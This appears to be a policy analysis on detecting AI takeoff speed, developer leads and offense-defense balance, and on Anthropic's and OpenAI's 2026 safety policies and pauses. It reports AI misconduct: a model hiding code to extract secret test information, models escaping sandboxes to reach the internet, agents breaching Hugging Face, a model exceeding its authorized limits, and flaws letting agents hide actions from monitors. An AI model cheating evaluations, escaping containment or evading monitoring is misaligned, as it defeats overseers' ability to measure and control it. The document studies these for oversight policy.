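A government that can respond in three months still has to recognize when to start. It needs signs that distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one, a wide lead from a narrow one, or an advantage for attackers from one for defenders.

### What makes a signpost useful

A signpost is useful only if it would differ between situations. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the polls and considered them very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons were that people answered with little effort and that one person's gain does not speed up the whole company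 by as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Programmers with AI would write much more code in a slow takeoff too, so this increase alone does not show that takeoff is fast.

The reading must also arrive early enough to act on. In November 2026, METR published an estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. By then, about a year had passed since the change began. Part of this delay is unavoidable, because a change in the rate of progress becomes visible only after several new models. But a government that needed another twelve months to impose a limit would be acting about two years after the change.

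Some signposts are also easy to manipulate, including by the AI model being tested. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. The model's measured capability depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

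Companies can change a model's test score without changing the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, when it ran inside specialized software that rival developers can't use. With the test's neutral software, it scored 62.7 percent. If a law were to take effect once a model scored 90 percent, the choice of software would decide whether it did.

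Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting thought existing benchmarks were poorly suited to policy, and speakers expected abilities such as automating research to emerge unevenly and bit by bit. A plan that takes effect when AI "automates research" may therefore have no clear start date.

### Takeoff speed

METR's best-known measure is the task horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model can complete it half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR had then. If a model completes nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much longer a task the model could complete.

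*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November to include much longer tasks, though METR had to estimate how long people would need for them. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months.

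A steady doubling does not by itself indicate a fast takeoff. If AI were speeding up its own development, each doubling would take less time than the last. If each took 10 percent less, three doublings would take 9.8 months instead of 10.8, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Ten doublings would take 23 months instead of 36. That difference would be obvious, but by then models would be completing tasks that take a person about 20 years.

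Most benchmarks also consist of tasks that a computer can check. METR's update included some tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Researchers need this kind of judgment to decide which experiments to run. Success on these tasks would probably be better evidence of a fast takeoff than another doubling of the time horizon.

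OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, AI agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so by that comparison, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

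Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do. He finds that the tasks models complete 80 percent of the time take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

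Naam's numbers are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a laboratory can hand to an agent, but they are weaker evidence against a fast takeoff. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months if real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's. Naam thinks they grow much more slowly, but researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the growth.

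The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Naam writes that the best scores have risen steadily for years and that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. A horizon that doubles every four months therefore corresponds to about 15 points a year. The index and the horizon largely measure the same thing, so an official who counted them as two independent signs would be too confident.

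#### Anthropic's pace of research

METR's estimate for Anthropic relies partly on the company's own version of the Epoch index. The 95 percent confidence interval around the figure of 1.9 is 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's broader conclusion that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, tentatively 80 percent.

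Anthropic's own reports were slower to reach this conclusion. METR (2026) had already found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November 10, Anthropic had treated its threshold for dramatic acceleration as reached in a filing for its stock market listing, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat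 alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

The estimate depends on which models one counts. With public models alone, one can argue that the rate of progress has not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration on public measures came from catching up with the leaders, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

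Researchers also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both findings can be true, because companies also spend money on staff, data and small experiments.

Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. His concern is reasonable, but with the details redacted, a government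 relying on published data would have to trust METR's judgment.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic separately estimated that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimates come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027.

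The share is a poor measure of speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast:

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Yet the share also leaves out Claude's help with research that people lead, and Anthropic told METR that this help is the main source of the acceleration.

### Lead

The most direct measure of a lead is how long a rival takes to match the leader's best model. Analysts can compare American models with Chinese ones, or closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. If the best scores rise by 15 points a year and a rival is 5 points behind, the lead is four months.

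A lead measured in months becomes ambiguous once AI speeds up the leader's research. If the leader gains 30 points a year on a capability index and the rival gains 15, a 5-point gap equals two months of the leader's progress but four months of the rival's. A government should therefore record both the gap in points and each side's rate of progress.

Comparing public models may also miss most of the lead. Anthropic had three unreleased models when METR's report appeared, and had finished training the first of them in July. A comparison of public models in early November therefore missed at least three months of Anthropic's progress. Rivals may have had unreleased models too, so Anthropic's lead was not necessarily three months longer than it looked.

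Open models can look closer to the frontier than they are. A developer can match a stronger model's score on a well-known test by training on that model's outputs or on problems similar to those in the test, without matching its ability on unfamiliar work. Private tests with new tasks give a better comparison.

Even an accurate comparison of the best models would measure only one kind of lead. Participants in the Federation's meeting noted that American companies often emphasize frontier breakthroughs, while China's "AI Plus" strategy aims to spread AI through existing industries. China could lead in the number of factories that use AI well even if its best model were a year behind.

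Chips are easier to count than capabilities. The Institute for Progress estimates cited earlier put American output of AI chips in 2026 at 43 to 111 times Huawei's, measured in computing power. Such a large gap is good evidence of an American advantage in making chips, but much weaker evidence of a lead in AI, because China also smuggles and rents chips, and efficiency gains reduce the number it needs.

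Early figures on how fast rivals copy breakthroughs make copying look faster than it is, because they include only breakthroughs that rivals have already copied. Suppose rivals copied three breakthroughs after two, three and four months, and have not copied two others after a year. The average for the three copied breakthroughs is three months, but the average for all five is at least 6.6 months.

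### Offense–defense balance

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests what advanced models can do in simulated cyberattacks. These tests can give early warning that a model is dangerous, but they measure the attacker's ability rather than the offense–defense balance. A simulated network may have nobody watching for intruders, and the company that owns a real network may be using the same model to find the network's flaws before attackers do.

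A better signpost is whether defenders install patches before attackers exploit the flaws. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw, while engineers take 20 days to write a patch and organizations take another 25 to install it. The organizations are exposed for 15 days. Now suppose AI makes both the attackers and the engineers ten times faster, but installation still takes 25 days. Attackers are ready after 3 days and the patch is in place after 27, so the exposure grows to 24 days. The organizations are less safe, even though a laboratory test would show equal gains for attackers and engineers.

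Analysts could track the offense–defense balance in cybersecurity by measuring the share of known software flaws that attackers exploit before most organizations have installed a patch. This figure would miss secret attacks and undisclosed flaws, and it could rise because companies became better at detecting intruders. Measuring it separately for banks, hospitals and small firms would help, since a bank may install a patch in a day and a small clinic may take a year.

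A single incident is limited evidence about the offense–defense balance. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a real company, but not how many similar attacks defenders would stop.

In biology, the signs are rarer and come later. The Federation's participants wanted governments to watch for increased bioweapons activity as an early warning. Suppose inspectors would have a 10 percent chance of detecting such activity in a given year if AI favored attackers and a 2 percent chance if it favored defenders. If both cases are equally likely at the start, a detection raises the probability that AI favors attackers to 83 percent, but a year without one lowers it only to 48 percent. Several years without a detection are therefore weak evidence of safety, and a detection may come too late to prevent harm.

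### How far one reading should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. One multiplies the odds before the reading by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the reading is in one situation as in the other:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an official starts at even odds between a fast and a slow takeoff, then sees a sign that is three times as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. The odds become 3 to 1, or 75 percent for a fast takeoff. If the sign is only 1.2 times as likely, she learns very little, because the odds become 1.2 to 1, or about 55 percent.

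A planner should decide in advance what the absence of a signal would mean. If a signal appears in 60 percent of fast takeoffs and 20 percent of slow ones, its likelihood ratio is 3. For a planner who starts with a 50 percent estimate of a fast takeoff, not seeing the signal lowers that estimate to 33 percent. But 40 percent of fast takeoffs would never produce the signal.

Six independent readings with a ratio of 1.2 would raise the chance to about 75 percent. The readings from METR and Epoch AI are far from independent because they come from similar tests on the same models, so she might learn little more from six of them than from one.

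A doubled research pace may be only weak evidence for a rapid takeoff over a gradual one, because people who expect a gradual takeoff also expect AI to speed up research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of seeing a doubled pace by late 2026 was 60 percent on the rapid view, 50 percent on the gradual view and 15 percent on the view that bottlenecks will hold AI back. An official who began with a third on each view would move to 48, 40 and 12 percent, so bottlenecks would seem much less likely, but the rapid view would be only slightly ahead of the gradual one.

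People who expected less acceleration have more reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What would justify a change of strategy

In the earlier example with invented scores, the government starts with a joint slowdown and even odds on each unknown. The table shows how strong a reading must be before another strategy has a higher average score. For takeoff speed, the table uses the version in which a slowdown scores 20 points lower in fast takeoffs, because otherwise no reading of takeoff speed alone would change the choice.

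| Finding | New strategy | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast | Push ahead | 62% | 1.6 |
| Lead is wide | Push ahead | 74% | 2.8 |
| AI favors defenders | Spread and defend | 78% | 3.6 |

A reading with a ratio of 3 would therefore justify a switch if it concerned takeoff speed or the lead, but not if it concerned the offense–defense balance. Switching itself also lowers the result. If it does so by 5 points, a switch is justified only once the probability of a fast takeoff reaches 77 percent, and a single reading with a ratio of 3 is no longer enough.

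Takeoff speed is now the best observed of the three unknowns. AI does enough research for outsiders to begin measuring its effect, and METR, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published figures. These figures cover only the start of a possible takeoff, so they are better evidence of the present pace than of what happens after AI passes human researchers. The lead comes second, and the offense–defense balance is the worst observed because it depends on what millions of organizations do with a fix once it is written.

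For takeoff speed, a reasonable trigger would be a second doubling of the research pace by the end of 2027, confirmed at more than one company by evaluators who can see unreleased models. The readings up to December 2026 fall short of that but are a good reason to prepare faster. For the lead, the evaluators would have to find that for about a year no rival's internal model had matched the leader's. A wide release of model weights should require the most evidence because nobody can undo it. It should come only after several quarters in which attackers exploited fewer flaws before organizations installed the patches, while attackers and defenders already had access to similar models.

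## Company policies that change when AI reaches set capabilities

Some AI companies already have frontier safety policies. Each policy lists capabilities the company considers dangerous and states in advance what it will do when one of its models has them. The company may strengthen its safeguards, restrict the model or pause. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI has a similar Preparedness Framework.

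In 2026, Anthropic replaced much of its policy, OpenAI began rewriting its own, and each company treated one of its most serious thresholds as reached.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that older versions of Anthropic's policy required certain safeguards at each capability level. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

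Anthropic dropped this pledge on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The difference is large for AI that can dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a system should be able to argue convincingly that not even a leading state could use it, or steal it, to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security of about SL4 on RAND's scale. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development, and risk assessments reviewed by an outside expert, but it does not promise SL4.

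Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company refusing to continue without SL4 might have to stop for two to three years while its competitors carried on. Anthropic argues that the least careful developers would then set the pace and the world might be less safe. It wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It would then wait until it could show that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. Anthropic would then wait until it matched them.

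Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless competitor. This is defensible, because pausing alone would achieve little, but the conditions are also hard to establish. Suppose Anthropic gives each of four competitors an independent 10 percent chance of soon developing such a model. It can then be only 66 percent sure that none will, which is hardly clear evidence. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, but it set no trigger.

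Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Under version 3.0 of the policy, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other companies would create anyway, the assessment also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

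Anthropic publishes these assessments every three to six months. If the length of the tasks AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will roughly triple when assessments are six months apart. Anthropic must also publish an update within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significant extra risk, but in a fast takeoff even 30 days could be too long.

### Changes to the thresholds

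Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, and three of these revisions changed a threshold. In February, the research threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach it. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the pace of progress to double compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

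Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. If more chips and better methods normally give developers the equivalent of nine times as much computing power in a year, doubling the pace would give them the equivalent of 81 times as much.

The July version also settles a case that had caused confusion. If AI speeds up research but other obstacles slow it by the same amount, Anthropic would not count the threshold as reached, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This is reasonable, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. But METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. If so, Anthropic was narrowing the definition at about the time it began to matter.

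Playtech reported that Anthropic nevertheless treated the threshold for dramatic acceleration as reached by November 10. Anthropic could have denied this on the grounds that METR's central estimate was slightly below a doubling. That it did not is good evidence that it had not changed the definition just to avoid the trigger. The evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic was about to sell shares, and a company in that position has legal reasons to reveal bad news.

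The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons became harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. In February, it covered AI that could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the AI must be able to replace one of the few leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, but damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is enough.

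### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, 2026, designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

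OpenAI had warned in early August, before the finding, that Astra might reach this level, and by August 18 it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring takes about 20 percent more computing power. At that rate, work that took ten weeks would take about twelve on the same chips.

According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can do little to check which account is right, but OpenAI's framework depends on having staff who can judge when a model has reached a capability threshold.

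OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3. Because the model had reached the highest threshold, the company strengthened its safeguards and limited the release. According to the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

Restricting access is a sensible hedge while the offense–defense balance is unknown, because OpenAI can widen access later. But it delays repairs at every organization outside the selected group, and it works only if nobody gets around the restrictions or steals the weights.

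### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work in 2026.

| What the company held back | What set it off | How long | Written trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some training, August | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's cyber capabilities | Two weeks, but until August 28 for its largest planned run | Partly |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September | A model reached the internet | 11 days | No, an incident |
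| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Results of internal tests | At least until November 18 | Unclear |
| Anthropic: general release of new advanced models, November | No particular incident | No end date reported | Unclear |
| Anthropic: start of its next training run, November | No particular incident | Six weeks | Unclear |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the August pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was running it. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, also mentions OpenAI's finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level. A written threshold therefore probably contributed to the pause, but the pause also came after the July attack on Hugging Face.

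In September, a model in training used a network configuration error to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

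Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet, and OpenAI then made repairs. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had reported further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

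GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI could easily reverse the decision to withhold it, but could not have undone harm from a model that exceeded its authority.

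On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next training run from November to January. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights. The pause came within three weeks of reports that Anthropic's research threshold had been reached, but the timing doesn't prove that reaching the threshold caused the pause.

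The incidents at OpenAI exposed a gap in policies based only on capabilities. Mengesha had warned in March, in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, that company policies had no explicit trigger for a model that escapes containment but can't improve itself. Companies could fill part of the gap with triggers based on behavior, for example by promising to stop a training run whenever a model leaves its sandbox.

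Such a trigger could come early enough to prevent harm. When OpenAI ran records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied this attack, and the next one may look different.

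### A waiting period between models

Anthropic also announced in November that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, a rule that bears directly on takeoff speed. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days when the new model is much more capable.

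The faster AI development gets, the more a waiting period slows it. A 14-day wait adds about 15 percent to the development time of a generation that takes three months, and doubles it for one that takes two weeks. The rule therefore slows development little in a slow takeoff. Even if training took no time, a company that waited 14 days could go through only about 26 generations a year, and one that waited 90 days only about four. But the rule doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, and it gives no protection against a competitor that doesn't wait.

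Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside customers. These reviews can catch dangers that no capability threshold covers. But the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the committee that may oversee their decisions is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

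### Retreat or revision

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments with its February revision, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. It could have foreseen both in 2023. Less than a year after dropping the pledge, Anthropic treated the research threshold as reached, and keeping the pledge might then have required a very long pause.

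In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the company had always said it might withdraw key commitments in its old policy if other developers made no similar ones. The employee concedes that readers could easily think the old policy was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A critic who replied on the forum LessWrong recalls hearing from Anthropic employees, on more than a dozen occasions, that it was binding.

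Both accounts can be true, because the written promise had an exception that employees may have left out when they described it. Anyone who trusted Anthropic because of what its employees said still has reason to feel misled, and the company can't regain that trust just by restoring the old text.

A company can change its plan in good faith, for example after discovering that a trigger measures the wrong thing. Anthropic's revisions of the research threshold fit this description fairly well, because the company explained the problem publicly and later treated the revised threshold as reached. The February change is different, because Anthropic kept the concern about dangerous capabilities but removed the most demanding response to them.

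The pauses are evidence that these companies sometimes act safely even when it hurts their business. Anthropic announced its delays 11 days after its stock market debut, while under pressure from investors. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

But these losses were limited. Suppose a company made no progress during a pause, while the length of tasks its competitors' models could finish kept doubling every 3.6 months. After 11 days, the company's models would handle tasks about 7 percent shorter than if it had not paused, and after six weeks about 23 percent shorter. Neither company has shown that it would accept a two-year pause. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage.

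### Making self-set triggers credible

A company could make its good faith easier to judge by setting rules in advance for how it revises its thresholds. Stricter thresholds could take effect at once, and looser ones only after 90 days or only for models whose training has not begun. The company could then correct a bad threshold but not escape one that its newest model was about to reach. In a fast takeoff, it could lose a lot by spending 90 days under a rule that was too strict by mistake. At present, Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

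A longer record would also help distinguish a company that follows the evidence from one that follows its convenience. Suppose the first loosens its rules in half of its revisions and the second does so in 90 percent. A single loosening is 1.8 times as likely from the second company, which is weak evidence, but four in a row are about ten times as likely. Anthropic's 2026 revisions included both loosening and tightening, though the February one mattered far more than the others.

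Public goals that a company sets and grades itself are weaker evidence. On October 6, Anthropic completed a goal for testing its safeguards almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The work is useful, but Anthropic wanted it anyway, so meeting the goal doesn't show what the company would do when safety and profit conflict.

Triggers would be more credible if outsiders could check them. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word in a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI reports that outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. The bonds in Mengesha's proposed registry of response plans would add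 a financial penalty for ignoring a trigger.

Letting outsiders decide would be a stronger test, because a company that only wanted room to retreat would resist it. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessments, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their criticism but can't block a model. Amodei now wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed third parties block training or release. OpenAI would rather have the companies agree on standards, but it hasn't said who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them.

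A company should keep the power to stop a model on its own, because outside decision-makers could be too slow in an emergency. But it could be required to get their consent before restarting training or loosening a threshold. Under that rule, OpenAI would have stopped just as quickly in September, but it could not have resumed on October 1 unless someone outside the company had checked the repairs.

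## Founding OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both began as attempts to make AI development safer. Their founders had to guess how far ahead the leading developer was, how fast takeoff would be and whether wide access to AI would help defenders. They needed chips, staff and money to act on those guesses, and the terms they accepted to get them limited what they could do later.

### OpenAI in 2015

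In December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Its founders wrote that AI had surprised people so often that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. They wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest to exist by then, so they started early. Starting early also looked cheap, since donors had pledged $1 billion and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

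The founders' emails, which became public through later litigation, show that they feared Google would lead in AI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. OpenAI was therefore a bet against one company holding a wide lead. The bet helps if Google would have abused such a lead, but it does harm if Google would have used the lead to be careful, because a close rival makes it harder to be careful.

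Their plan also favored wide access. Musk said in an interview at the launch that the best defense against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, and OpenAI promised to share any patents and encourage its researchers to publish. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the original announcement, in which the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The version now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely". That may be just an edit, but the word left room to withhold a system if it would help attackers more than defenders.

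OpenAI's founders took no public position on takeoff speed, but Ilya Sutskever, its research director, discussed it in a January 2016 email to his colleagues. He argued that if takeoff was fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware. He thought openness was right for the time being, partly because it attracted researchers, but that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AI. Musk agreed. Their plan did not specify what would prompt OpenAI to start sharing less, and most of the public did not know that the openness was temporary.

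OpenAI's 2018 charter came closer to setting a trigger. It promised that if another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise could have reduced the number of competitors, but OpenAI would judge both the rival's values and its chances. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

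### Anthropic in 2021

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out their reasoning in retrospect, so it may be tidier than what they believed at the time. OpenAI's founders had stressed how unpredictable AI was, but Anthropic's founders thought that part of it had become predictable. Several of them had worked out scaling laws, which describe how AI improves with more computation and data, and had then led the training of GPT-3. They expected rapid progress to continue and thought that using AI in AI research could make the transition to very capable systems especially fast.

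They gave several reasons why safety research needed the largest models. Some dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them were likely to produce convincing evidence.

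Anthropic acknowledged that a company built on this reasoning might speed up the technology it feared. It generally did not publish research that made its models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only once the best public systems had narrowed the gap. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Claude was still private. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the commercial race by some months but could not prevent it.

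Anthropic spread its research over three scenarios for how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and reduce near-term harms |
| Intermediate | A catastrophe is plausible, but a large research effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
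| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI that is broadly more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and raise the alarm |

In a nearly pessimistic case, Anthropic thought the world might have to halt AI progress while safety research continued.

This hedges only against uncertainty about how hard safety is, not about the lead, takeoff speed or the offense–defense balance. It also applies only to the choice of research projects, since Anthropic would build frontier models in every scenario until the alarm. In a pessimistic scenario, founding the company helps only if the alarm comes in time and people act on it. Anthropic warned that such a world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI existed. It also planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. That would have tied the alarm to a decision to stop,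 but Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause.

In *Anthropic*, a note on the essay, Matuschak objects that the essay doesn't discuss incentives. He argues that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist it needs a long defense. He also objects that the essay doesn't explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. Both objections concern the period after the founding, when good intentions alone no longer guide the company.

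### OpenAI's investors and its board

OpenAI raised about $130 million in donations, 13 percent of the sum pledged. In December 2018, Musk, who had left the board, told its leaders that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately, or they should forget about it. In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

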